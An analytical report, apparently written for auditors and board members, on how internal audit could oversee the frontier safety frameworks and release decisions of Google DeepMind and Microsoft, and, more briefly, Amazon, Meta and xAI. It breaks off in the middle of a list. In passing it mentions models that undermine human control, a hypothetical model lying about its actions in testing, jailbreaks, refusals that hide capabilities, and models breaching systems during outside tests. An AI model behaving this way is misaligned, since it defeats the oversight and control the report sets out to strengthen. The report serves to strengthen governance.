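An internal auditor from Google would probably start with Google DeepMind's written rules for releasing a model. The lab publishes these rules, which are fairly detailed about what it must test but much vaguer about who decides on a release. The lab also has several review bodies, but none does the job of internal audit. In 2026, Google changed the lab's leadership and announced that one of the lab's main safety teams would move elsewhere in the company.

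The rules in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 on April 17, cover only severe risks from the most capable models. Other Google policies cover areas such as child safety and medical information.

### The thresholds

The lab's central concept is the Critical Capability Level, an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

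| Risk | Tracked level | Critical level | Recommended security at the critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps attackers with low to medium resources cause significant harm | Helps the same attackers cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | None | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Can substantially change people's beliefs and behavior where the stakes are high | 2+ |
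| AI research and loss of control | Might be stealthy and aware enough to undermine human control | Has substantially sped up AI progress | 3 |
| | | Can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a US research organization. They describe how well a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, are protected. Google's "2+" adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

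An auditor would find some of these thresholds hard to apply. The two for weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google doesn't explain the difference in practice. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post giving the personal view of a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, points this out. A model reaches the threshold for speeding up AI research only once it "has been used" to accelerate progress, so the lab could confirm that a model had reached it only after the acceleration had happened.

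### From the first test to the release

Before the first external release of a new Gemini model, the lab's staff must assess how close it is to each critical level. They rely mainly on "early warning evaluations", which test for specific dangerous abilities such as hacking, and they give the model tools and extra computing power to see what users might get it to do. Each critical level also has an alert threshold slightly below it, in case a model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment.

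This model crosses the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so staff analyze the risk, with internal and outside experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. If they conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That could be reasonable if the old threshold was too cautious, but an auditor should look closely whenever the lab responds to an alert by changing the threshold.

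If the model has reached the critical level, the lab must protect the weights against theft and add safeguards against misuse. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or verify who they are. Testers then try to get around the safeguards. Staff assess the remaining risk and must also write a safety case.

The lab can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. If later monitoring leads staff to make a material change to the safety case, they must resubmit it to that function.

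For the thresholds on AI research and loss of control, some internal uses also need the same approval first. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced this requirement for "large-scale internal deployments" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 refers instead to "high-risk" deployments, such as using a model to automate AI research or build Google's security infrastructure. A tool that only ten researchers use could therefore need approval, while one that thousands of employees use for routine office work might not.

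The hacking model wouldn't need this approval for use inside Google unless it also reached one of those thresholds. The lab considers its background checks and access restrictions enough protection against employees who might misuse a model. A technology auditor could test both controls without being an AI specialist.

The lab may also skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a small group of trusted testers and the governance function accepts the risk, or when staff judge that an updated model hasn't changed enough to matter. Staff may run lighter versions of the tests to confirm that judgment, but they don't have to. If they misjudge an update, the reviewers might never see the test results that would have revealed the mistake.

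The rules also leave a lot to judgment. When deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable, the lab may consider whether a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards. It may also accept less than the recommended security, for instance if its protection matches what other developers give comparable models. Google argues that its own release adds little danger when the same ability is already available elsewhere. That is often true, but under these rules two models with identical test results could get different decisions depending on what competitors had done. An auditor would therefore have to judge whether the lab compared its model with competitors' models honestly, as well as check scores against thresholds.

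### Three sentences on governance

Version 3.1 also adds a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google DeepMind describes its internal governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and its responsibilities for risk as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The last sentence mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight".

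An auditor can learn from these sentences that reviews exist and that staff can take a problem to someone more senior, but not who that person is. Elsewhere in the document, the decision belongs to the unnamed governance function. At least once a year, the lab must also assess whether its rules are still adequate and whether it has followed them. That assessment goes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which could mean Alphabet's board or a committee of Google executives.

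The document doesn't mention internal audit, Alphabet or Alphabet's board. It lists "auditing" among possible safeguards against misaligned models, but the word very likely means checking what a model has done. Outside review is optional, since the lab involves external experts as needed and "may" engage governments where appropriate.

The yearly assessment of whether the lab has followed its rules is the closest thing in the framework to an internal audit. If the lab's own staff carry it out, it is a self-assessment, which the EU's Code of Practice allows. Alphabet's internal auditors could do it instead without Google changing the framework.

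The GovAI researcher considers version 3.1 an improvement overall but calls the governance section "thin". According to the post, Google doesn't explain who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, how escalation works, or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also doesn't say when outside experts would take part or what information they would get. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

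This criticism seems right for a public document, but Google may have an internal manual that answers all these questions. California's SB 53 also gives the company a legal reason to publish little. An auditor could ask for the manual on the first day, and if there isn't one, that would be a serious first finding.

The governance section may have been influenced by Commitment 8 of the EU Code, which Google signed. But the published framework doesn't identify who provides the internal assurance that the Code requires.

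The directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited could also use the yearly assessment, though they are probably not its intended audience. Neither of the two directors named in the company's 2024 accounts is among the leaders the lab names for its safety councils. But they vouched for the company's risk management in those accounts, so they have good reason to ask for the assessment even if nobody sends it to them.

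### Who reviews the models

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) is more specific about who decides. The lab's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", so it is probably all or part of the framework's governance function. Separate reviews cover the products Google builds on the models.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the lab's own two safety councils as they stood before the August changes. A third council, which includes members of Alphabet's board, considers the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

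| Body | Members disclosed | Role | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | None | Approves model releases | First |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises teams | Mostly second |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, a cofounder and chief AGI scientist | Works to protect the lab's processes, systems and research against extreme risks from future AGI | Second |
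| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, not named | Makes recommendations to the board and management | None |
| AI responsibility team | About 90 staff | Tests models for weapons risks and studies chatbots' effects on people | Mostly second |

Google doesn't use the three lines model to describe these bodies, and some are hard to place. The Launch Review forum fits best in the first line because approving a release is a management decision. If its members were independent reviewers who could overrule the lab's executives, it would look more like the second line. It couldn't be the third line, because an auditor who had approved a release couldn't judge that decision impartially.

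The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates other people's work, which is typical of the second line. It also monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments, according to Google DeepMind (2025). But the lab describes the council as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams, and doesn't mention a power to stop them. One co-chair, Ibrahim, is also the lab's chief operating officer. The other, King, was one of the three executives who announced the 2025 version of the framework. It makes sense for someone who knows the rules well to help teams follow them, but somebody else should check whether the rules work.

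The AGI Safety Council has the same limits as a source of assurance. Legg's long experience may make him an excellent judge of extreme risks, but he is also one of the lab's founders and senior scientists, and internal audit needs people whose positions don't depend on the lab.

The AGI Futures Council has the closest connection to Alphabet's board. Its subjects include technical safety and security, so the directors on it may learn things that they wouldn't learn from a financial audit. However, the council advises on long-term questions, and Google doesn't describe it as testing controls. Its other members are senior managers, so the directors may hear mainly the executives' view of the risks.

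Alphabet's internal auditors report independently to its Audit Committee, but neither Google nor the lab describes any of these bodies as doing so. The bodies might still be very good at their jobs. A strong second line would make the auditors' work easier, because they could check its reviews instead of trying to repeat them.

Google has also used more outside testers than the framework requires. For Gemini 3, it gave early access to bodies including the UK government's AI Security Institute, and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It also published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to release. The outside testers could find a danger that the lab had missed, but they couldn't learn from testing Gemini 3 alone whether the Launch Review forum had ever refused a release.

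### New leadership in August

In a change that Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind and Hassabis became its chair. Hassabis wrote in a memo that he was giving up "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to have more time for "big picture" projects, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*.

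Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu's previous jobs included chief AI architect. He is now the senior first-line manager for models he helped develop. Someone in that job should understand the technology, and his background may help him recognize a serious warning. But because of that background, it is also more important that the models' reviewers can safely disagree with him.

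He took over when Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Axios also reports that Jeff Dean, until then chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company in which Google would invest. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind* (2026) attributes the lab's troubles partly to late models. A lab that is behind schedule has more reason to hurry its safety reviews, though none of this shows that anyone skipped one.

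Hassabis might act as a counterweight in his new role, since he knows the lab well and no longer has to meet its deadlines. But the title of chair doesn't by itself give him power over releases. An auditor should find out whether Hassabis, Pichai or anyone else now hears an objection if Kavukcuoglu overrules a reviewer.

### The responsibility team's move

Later that month, news broke that Google would move the AI responsibility team out of the lab and into its global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo reported the plan in the Wall Street Journal after the newspaper saw an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The move was due in early September (DIGITIMES, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026), as part of a wider reorganization.

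The team's work includes testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, which are among the severe risks in the framework. Some members worried that they would lose independence and know less about what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that some members asked to transfer to research teams staying in the lab, and that Google refused.

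Google denied that the change would affect its safety programs. It told the Journal that many teams across the company work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". In the statement, as Blueprint for Free Speech quotes it, Google doesn't say whether the team would keep the same access to models under development.

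There is a reasonable case for the move. Inside the lab, the team ultimately answered to the person responsible for releasing models. Its managers in global affairs don't have to meet Gemini's deadlines, so they may find it easier to stand by a bad test result. The move could also bring the team closer to Alphabet's board. Kent Walker, who led global affairs when Google signed the EU Code in 2025, co-chairs the Trust and Compliance Council, which helps Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee. If Walker still leads global affairs, a warning from the team could reach that committee without passing through the lab's management.

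But distance from the developers helps little if the team can't see their work. In April 2024, Google made nearly the opposite argument when it moved Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind, explaining in *Building for our AI future* that this would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google may have learned something since then, or its structure may have changed enough to justify a different answer, but its published reply to the Journal doesn't explain why closeness has become less important.

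The team no longer reports to a manager who wants to release models, but global affairs has its own conflict of interest. Its staff try to persuade governments that Google's products are safe and that new rules should not be too strict. A test showing that a Gemini model could help someone make a biological weapon would be inconvenient for them, especially while legislators were debating a law, so the team's new manager may want to avoid bad news about the models.

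The staff's worry about access seems more serious than the possible gain in independence. A second-line team needs to see a model while the developers can still change it, and members who knew the work asked to stay. It might be best to give the team a manager outside both the lab and global affairs, and a written right to see models and test results.

Alphabet's internal auditors could find out which side was right fairly easily by comparing model releases from the months before and after the move. For each release, they could check how long the team had the model before launch, which tests it ran, and what happened when it objected. If the team now gets models later or has to ask the lab for results it used to see automatically, the move has weakened the second line.

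## Microsoft, with Amazon, Meta and xAI for comparison

Microsoft's published safety rules mention internal audit, unlike Google DeepMind's. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, states that it is subject to the company's wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". This is the document's only mention of internal audit.

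### What the sentence commits Microsoft to

"Subject to" means that Microsoft's auditors may examine how the company applies the framework, not that they have done so or will by any particular date. Elsewhere in the framework, Microsoft promises to retest models at least every six months, to discuss improvements to the framework at least once a year, and to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them. But it sets no interval for internal audit, so one audit in ten years wouldn't clearly break the audit commitment.

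Microsoft also leaves the scope of the audit open. Internal audit could mean spending a morning confirming that the framework was updated on time, or three months repeating tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Microsoft doesn't specify what skills the auditors need or who should receive their conclusions about a model release. It promises to publish information about a model's abilities, test results and risk rating, but doesn't promise to publish audit findings.

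The sentence about internal audit is probably not a response to the new AI laws, although much of the 2026 revision was. Microsoft doesn't list it among the changes, and the section that now contains it, "Oversight and reporting channels", was already in the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). Mentioning internal audit carries some legal risk, because California can penalize a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, but the promise is so vague that it would be hard to break.

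Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (October 2025) gives more detail about the auditors. Their job is to provide assurance that the company is "appropriately addressing its risks", and the board's Audit Committee reviews their assessment every quarter. They work with the risk management team to focus on the most significant risks. They also review Microsoft's programs for complying with regulations around the world.

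That last duty seems the most likely to lead auditors to the AI safety work. Microsoft uses AI laws to decide which models the framework covers, so a review of how the company complies with the EU's AI Act would probably involve the framework too. But the auditors might only confirm that the required documents exist. The proxy statement mentions AI in connection with the auditors only as a tool they use in their own work.

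Microsoft's head of internal audit may also be responsible for the risk management she audits. According to *Julia Charter*, a profile on The Org, a site that collects company organization charts, Julia Denman has been Microsoft's chief audit and risk executive since 2014 and reports to the Audit Committee. Her title suggests that she has both roles, but the profile is weak evidence for the details. The IIA's standards allow this combination if the company has safeguards, such as having someone else audit the areas she manages. Microsoft's board should be able to explain who gives it an independent view of the risk team's work on AI.

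### Which models the framework covers

The framework applies to models Microsoft develops if they fall under the frontier rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Microsoft doesn't name any models. Those built by Mustafa Suleyman's organization, Microsoft AI, would be covered once they were large enough for one of these laws to apply. The thresholds depend largely on the computing power used in training, so an auditor should begin with a list of every model Microsoft has trained and the computing records for each. A model missing from that list might never get a safety test under the framework.

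The framework mostly excludes models from outside developers. If Microsoft puts an OpenAI model into Copilot unchanged, the framework doesn't require Microsoft to test it for severe risks. The framework applies only if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes the model, which means training it further by enough to pass the one-third test in the European Commission's guidelines.

Microsoft may often not know how much computing power another company used to train a model. In that case, it assumes 10^25 operations, and the threshold for fine-tuning is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Suppose Microsoft spends 10^25 operations fine-tuning a model that took 6 × 10^25 to train. If Microsoft knows the original figure, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 and the framework doesn't cover the new model, but under the default assumption it does. The default is cautious for very large models, and an auditor should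 ask for the evidence whenever Microsoft relies on a figure higher than the default.

The models that the framework doesn't cover still come under Microsoft's broader AI governance program. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2025–2026 describes a central process that checks, before release, whether teams have dealt with the risks properly. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*, reports that the company has also reorganized its internal Responsible AI Standard around models, platform services and applications. This structure makes sense for a company that sells products built on other companies' models, because Copilot can create risks that the original developer never tested for.

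The central process looks like second-line work. For an OpenAI model inside Copilot, an internal auditor might find out what OpenAI told Microsoft about its own tests and whether the reviewers had questioned that information.

### From the first tests to a release

Suppose Microsoft AI trains a new model that is large enough to be covered and turns out to be good at hacking.

Staff first run what Microsoft calls a leading indicator assessment, a group of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for general skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. The benchmarks don't measure dangerous abilities directly, but a model that does very well on them is more likely to have them. Staff must run the benchmarks during pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), when pre-training ends, after the later stages of training, and before deployment. An auditor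 could check this timing without much knowledge of AI by comparing the test dates with the training logs.

Microsoft also requires the benchmarks to be difficult enough that the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every model passes can't give a warning. An auditor could check when the team last replaced a benchmark. It would be harder to judge whether a model's results should have triggered the next stage, because Microsoft publishes no score at which a model counts as "demonstrating frontier capabilities". If the team has an internal cutoff, the auditor should find out whether anyone raised it after seeing a model's results.

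This model does well enough to need a deeper assessment, in which testers measure its ability to help with cyberattacks. They may train it further on hacking, connect it to useful tools or have several copies work together, to avoid underestimating what an attacker could get out of it. They must record their assumptions, their method and any concerns about whether the test was valid. An auditor would find those concerns especially useful, because they show what worried the testers at the time and the auditor can check whether the people who approved the release saw them.

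Outside experts sometimes carry out the tests or review Microsoft's own. Internal experts who are independent of the team that built the model decide whether to involve them. An auditor could check that independence from the reporting lines, and could also look for cases where the internal experts wanted an outside test and someone refused.

The testers then rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous ability, before taking safeguards into account. For hacking, a medium rating means that a model helps an unskilled person with parts of a simple attack, such as choosing targets for phishing. A high rating, which this model gets, means that it gives someone with low to medium skill "meaningful uplift" in carrying out a highly disruptive attack. Microsoft doesn't define "meaningful", so two careful testers could disagree about the same results.

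Some of the other ratings would need close attention as well:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model can rate low because it "does not respond" to dangerous questions. A model trained to refuse might therefore look safe even though it has the knowledge. An auditor should check that the testers had removed or got around the refusals before they gave the first rating.
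- For autonomy, a medium rating covers software tasks that would take a person a few hours, and a high rating covers tasks worth several days of work. A model that reliably completes one-day tasks falls between the two. The difference matters because a model with a medium rating can go ahead under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules, while one with a high rating needs further review.

Microsoft may also consider how much the model adds to what attackers can already get from other tools, including models that anyone can download. An auditor would have to check that Microsoft made this comparison honestly, as with Google's similar rule.

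The model needs more protection because it is rated high for hacking. Microsoft must secure the weights against most criminal groups and against insiders, for example by encrypting them and limiting who has access. It might also train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, watch for abuse, or release it to trusted users first. The level of security required depends on the model's rating before safeguards, which is sensible because a thief could train the refusals away. An auditor could check who has access to the weights.

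Microsoft hasn't finished its security rules for models rated critical. It lists measures the rules "will likely include", such as tamper-resistant workstations. An auditor could test whether Microsoft had protected such a model as well as it intended, but couldn't confirm that it had met the standard.

Testers then assess the hacking model again with the safeguards in place. If Microsoft can't lower the model's risk to medium or low, it has promised to pause development and deployment until it can. An auditor should count how many rounds of testing this took. If the model failed three times and passed on the fourth, the safeguards may have improved, or the testers may have changed the test.

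### Who approves the release

The test results go to the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, with a recommendation to deploy the model. The recommendation has to make the case that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. It is similar to a short safety case, though Microsoft doesn't call it one. The officers decide whether to approve the recommendation.

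The officers can also delegate the decision, which is probably the weakest point in the process. Microsoft doesn't name the officers or explain who may act for them. The experts who decide whether to bring in outsiders must be independent of the development team, but Microsoft sets no such condition for a delegate who approves a release. A manager in Microsoft AI could conceivably approve a model his own group built. An auditor should ask for the written delegation behind each approval and find out whom the delegate reports to.

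The same officers or delegates are responsible for judging whether staff made a good-faith attempt to discover what the model could do. They should make that judgment, but they can't give independent assurance about a process that ends in their own decision. An internal auditor could do so by comparing the full test results for each release with the recommendation, to see whether anything important was left out, and by checking how long the officers had the papers before they signed. The auditor would have reason to question an approval given twenty minutes after a 200-page file arrived.

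The framework doesn't require anyone to tell the board about a high rating or a disputed approval. Employees can report concerns, anonymously if they like, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. An auditor could follow some of these reports to see who read them and what changed. The framework is also unclear about whether "deployment" includes use inside Microsoft. If it doesn't, researchers could use a powerful unreleased model to automate AI research without the officers' approval, a case that Google DeepMind's rules do cover.

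After the release, staff must repeat the leading indicator assessment at least every six months, because better tools can make an existing model more capable. They repeat the deeper assessment only if something materially changes the model's risks, such as letting customers fine-tune it. A missed six-month assessment would be much easier to spot than a change that should have led to a deeper assessment but that nobody considered material.

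### Two risks without thresholds

In the 2026 revision, Microsoft added two dangerous abilities to the three it already tracked. One is loss of control, where a model undermines people's ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down. The other is harmful manipulation, where a model distorts people's beliefs or behavior at scale. Microsoft sets out no risk levels for either, and is still researching how to test for them before deployment and what level of risk to accept.

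The framework requires staff to rate each model for all five tracked abilities using the published thresholds, but two of the abilities have none. The recommendation to the executive officers must include an argument that the model's risk is low or medium, but nobody has defined "medium" for loss of control.

An auditor can't supply the missing threshold. Suppose testers find that the hacking model lied about its actions in 4 of 200 trials. The auditor could check the count but, without a threshold, couldn't determine whether the result was acceptable under Microsoft's rules or whether the model should have been released. If the auditor invented a threshold, internal audit would be making the management decision it is supposed to check.

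The auditor could still report the missing thresholds as a serious finding without understanding machine learning. The auditor could also ask who is responsible for finishing them, whether that person has a deadline, and what happened to models released after February 2026. If the recommendation for one of those models rated its loss-of-control risk as "low", somebody must have had a basis for that rating. If it left the rating out, the officers should have known that they were approving the model without one.

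In Microsoft's defense, nobody has very good tests for these risks, and admitting that the criteria are unfinished is better than publishing a number without evidence to support it. Google DeepMind has published levels for similar risks, but an auditor would struggle to apply some of them. However, Microsoft has set no date for completing its criteria. The closest it has to a deadline is the yearly discussion of the framework, next due by February 2027. Until then, it could at least adopt an interim rule, for instance that any sign of deception in testing goes to an executive officer, never to a delegate.

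### The committee for AI and the committee for auditors

Unlike Alphabet, Microsoft explicitly assigns responsible AI to a board committee, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Its charter, as quoted by Microsoft, covers policies, programs and risks concerning "responsible artificial intelligence". The Audit Committee oversees internal audit. Microsoft described the two committees as follows in October 2025.

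| | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Audit Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Role in AI | Oversees responsible AI, and the risks of AI governance and regulation | None by name |
| Role in internal audit | None mentioned | Oversees it and reviews its assessment every quarter |
| Other work | Climate, antitrust, privacy, national security, trade, human rights, lobbying | Accounts, outside auditor, legal compliance, information systems and security |
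| Meetings in the year to June 2025 | 4 | 8 |
| Members | Penny Pritzker (chair), Reid Hoffman, Catherine MacGregor, John Stanton, Emma Walmsley | Hugh Johnston (chair), Teri List, Carlos Rodriguez, John Stanton |

The Audit Committee asks about significant risks of all kinds, but it doesn't have to assess how management controls risks that the board has kept for itself or given to another committee. The board has kept AI strategy and cybersecurity, and has given AI governance and regulation to the other committee. So on a strict reading, the directors who hear from the auditors don't have to assess how management controls most of the risks from AI.

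The exception doesn't stop the auditors from examining AI, and the Audit Committee would still oversee their work if they did. The committee also oversees Microsoft's risk processes and legal compliance, so it has ample reason to take an interest in AI. Microsoft says the committee relies on the expertise of management, the internal auditor and the outside auditor. Alphabet's charter doesn't name its internal auditors as a source of expertise its committee relies on.

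Pritzker's committee, which oversees responsible AI, gets regular updates from management. If an auditor found that a delegate had approved three models without reading the test results, the Audit Committee might hear about it within the quarter. Unless someone passed the finding on, Pritzker's committee might hear only that Microsoft had released three models and that its governance program was going well.

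In October 2025, Stanton was the only director on both committees, whereas the same three directors sit on both of Alphabet's. Information could also pass between the committees through the full board, to which both report, but its chair, Satya Nadella, is also the chief executive to whom Suleyman reports. The independent directors do meet without management at every quarterly board meeting. It would be safer for the committee for responsible AI to receive any audit report on AI directly, and for its members to be able to question the head of internal audit without management in the room.

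Four meetings a year also seems few for a committee with so many subjects. Even if each meeting lasted a whole day and the committee split its time equally among the ten social and environmental matters Microsoft lists, responsible AI would get less than half a day a year. The committee no doubt spends more time on AI than on some of the others, but Microsoft doesn't disclose how much.

Microsoft (2026) announced in May that Carmine Di Sibio, the former head of the accounting firm EY, was joining the Audit Committee. He presumably knows a lot about auditing, which should help him judge whether the internal auditors have done enough work to support a conclusion. Microsoft filed its next proxy statement on October 21, 2026. Johnston, who still chaired the Audit Committee, and Hoffman are leaving the board in December, according to Bishop's *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for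 its board* (2026).

Walmsley also decided not to stand again, for reasons unrelated to any disagreement with the company, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026). Shareholders vote on the remaining 11 candidates on December 8, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* notice. The board will lose two of the five directors who were overseeing responsible AI in October 2025, as well as the chair of the committee that hears from the auditors. It could use the vacancies to put a second director on both committees.

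### Amazon, Meta and xAI

Amazon and Meta are organized much like Microsoft. Each is a large listed company that has no parent and develops AI in-house. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is more like Google DeepMind because it belongs to a group with a different main business. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired it in February 2026.

In the table below, "not confirmed" marks an open question. It doesn't mean that the company has disclosed nothing.

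| Company | Ownership | Does its safety framework mention internal audit? | Board committee for AI risk | Board committee for internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Listed company | Yes, in one sentence | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee; full board for AI strategy | Audit Committee |
| Amazon | Listed company | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Probably its audit committee |
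| Meta | Listed company | Not confirmed | A board committee, according to SHARE | Probably its audit committee |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, whose listing status is not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice, on internal assurance, applies to Amazon and xAI but not to Meta, which refused to sign the Code. A shareholder or journalist could reasonably ask Amazon and xAI who provides this assurance and whether that person also works on releasing models.

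The requirements for xAI depend largely on whether SpaceX's shares are listed. If they aren't, SpaceX generally wouldn't have to make the yearly assessment of financial controls that Sarbanes-Oxley requires. If SpaceX were newly listed, it would have to start making that assessment after a transition period, but it would need an internal audit function only if it had listed on the New York Stock Exchange rather than Nasdaq.

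Even then, a new audit team would have a lot of financial work to do before it got to Grok. But SpaceX might have an advantage over the software companies, because a rocket company already has to think about accidents that could kill people who aren't its customers. Its auditors may therefore be readier to count harm to the public as an impact when they decide what to audit.

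## What an audit of AI safety would have to test

The most detailed proposal for what an audit of an AI unit should test comes from Gomez and colleagues, who divide the work into three levels: the model, the systems around it, and the governance of both. They drew on auditing standards and practice in other industries. Their paper proposes a design and does not report results from audits carried out at an AI lab.

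### The model, the systems and the governance

At the model level, auditors check the lab's claims about what the model can and will do. They ask whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries hard to get around them.

This work takes AI safety specialists, secure access to the model and a lot of computing time. The findings go out of date faster than any others, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and the lab keeps changing the model. Gomez and colleagues doubt that such audits are always feasible for unreleased models, which may change too quickly. Testing a model, however well, also can't show whether someone could steal its weights.

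At the system level, auditors test the controls around the model. They check who can use it before release, how well the lab protects its weights, and whether anyone acts on alerts. With permission, an auditor could copy a large harmless file out of the research cluster and time how long staff take to respond. Most of the skills needed come from ordinary IT and security auditing. The findings stay valid longer than findings about the model itself, since a lab replaces its access and logging systems less often than its models. But these tests can show only that the lab would notice a jailbreak, not how often jailbreaks succeed or whether the lab should have released the model.

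Governance audits examine who makes the decisions, what those people knew, and whether the lab keeps its public commitments. An experienced auditor can do most of this with interviews, minutes and walkthroughs, so it is the cheapest level of audit. But the paperwork can be in order while the controls fail. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known software flaws unpatched, which hackers then exploited.

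Audit findings about governance can go out of date quickly. In August 2026 Google DeepMind got a new head, and Google planned to move the lab's responsibility team elsewhere by early September. An audit of release decisions that finished in July would have described reporting lines that were out of date within weeks. Gomez and colleagues expect governance findings to last longest because decision-making structures seldom change, but after a reorganization on that scale, auditors should look again without waiting for the next scheduled audit.

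Gomez and colleagues think an audit that combines the levels gives the most durable assurance. A parent company's auditors will find governance and systems easier to audit, so they will be tempted to stop there. They should include at least one test of a model in each major audit, or they could repeat the Equifax mistake and approve a well-documented process that relies on bad tests.

### Staffing

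Gomez and colleagues compare an in-house team, a fully outsourced one, and co-sourcing, which mixes the two. An in-house team knows the company and keeps confidential information inside it, but outsiders may say the company is assessing itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it needs access to more sensitive information and may also want to sell the company consulting.

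A company can later change how much of its audit work it outsources. Monzo, a British digital bank, had a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that an AI developer gets the most flexibility from its own chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. The case for this seems even stronger in a corporate group. Gomez and colleagues assume that an in-house team can draw on the developer's technical expertise but may need to learn how to audit. At Alphabet and Microsoft, the parent already has experienced auditors, but much of the AI expertise belongs to the people under audit.

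The specialists shouldn't come from the organization that ran the lab's original tests, because they would be checking their own work. Few organizations run such tests, so this could rule out some of the best candidates.

Outside testing can also cause harm. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue, but the labs disclosed it separately, and Google disclosed it last. A co-sourcing contract should specify where the tests run, who can stop them, and how soon the chief audit executive must hear about an accident, so that the executive can tell the directors before they read about it in the news.

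### Frequency

Auditors have to decide how often to update the audit plan and how often to revisit each area. The plan can go out of date quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks they carried out with its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation, as Gomez and colleagues recount.

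Companies in other industries typically audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues think that is reasonable for a lab's governance and its more stable systems. They suggest auditing the fastest-changing areas every three or six months, at least after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in capability. For a sudden problem, auditors could do a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives more limited assurance.

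Even a rapid audit can be slow by the standards of an AI lab. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model on September 30. Google then released Carbon at the end of October, Hydrogen on November 12 and Neon on November 18, according to the Chinese news report *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (凤凰网, 2026). A seven-week audit of Argon that began on the day of the announcement would have ended as Neon came out. By then, its findings on Argon's hacking ability might have been of little use. A finding that Argon's reviewers got the test results too late would still have mattered, because the same people would probably review the next model.

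More frequent audits also create more work, mostly for the safety staff. The people who can answer the auditors' questions are often the ones who should be testing the next model. Schuett lists this added friction among the main drawbacks of internal audit.

One way to reduce the burden is continuous auditing, where software collects and checks evidence all the time. The software could record the version and approval date of every release, leaving auditors to do interviews once or twice a year. But someone has to check the software too, and Gomez and colleagues warn that many audit teams lack the skills to build it.

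### Access to sensitive information

Internal auditors are supposed to have access to everything they need, but everyone who can reach a model's weights is another person who might leak them. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four types:

- **Structural:** organization charts, policies and board minutes.
- **Procedural:** documents on how the tests and controls should work.
- **Operational:** interviews, walkthroughs and incident records.
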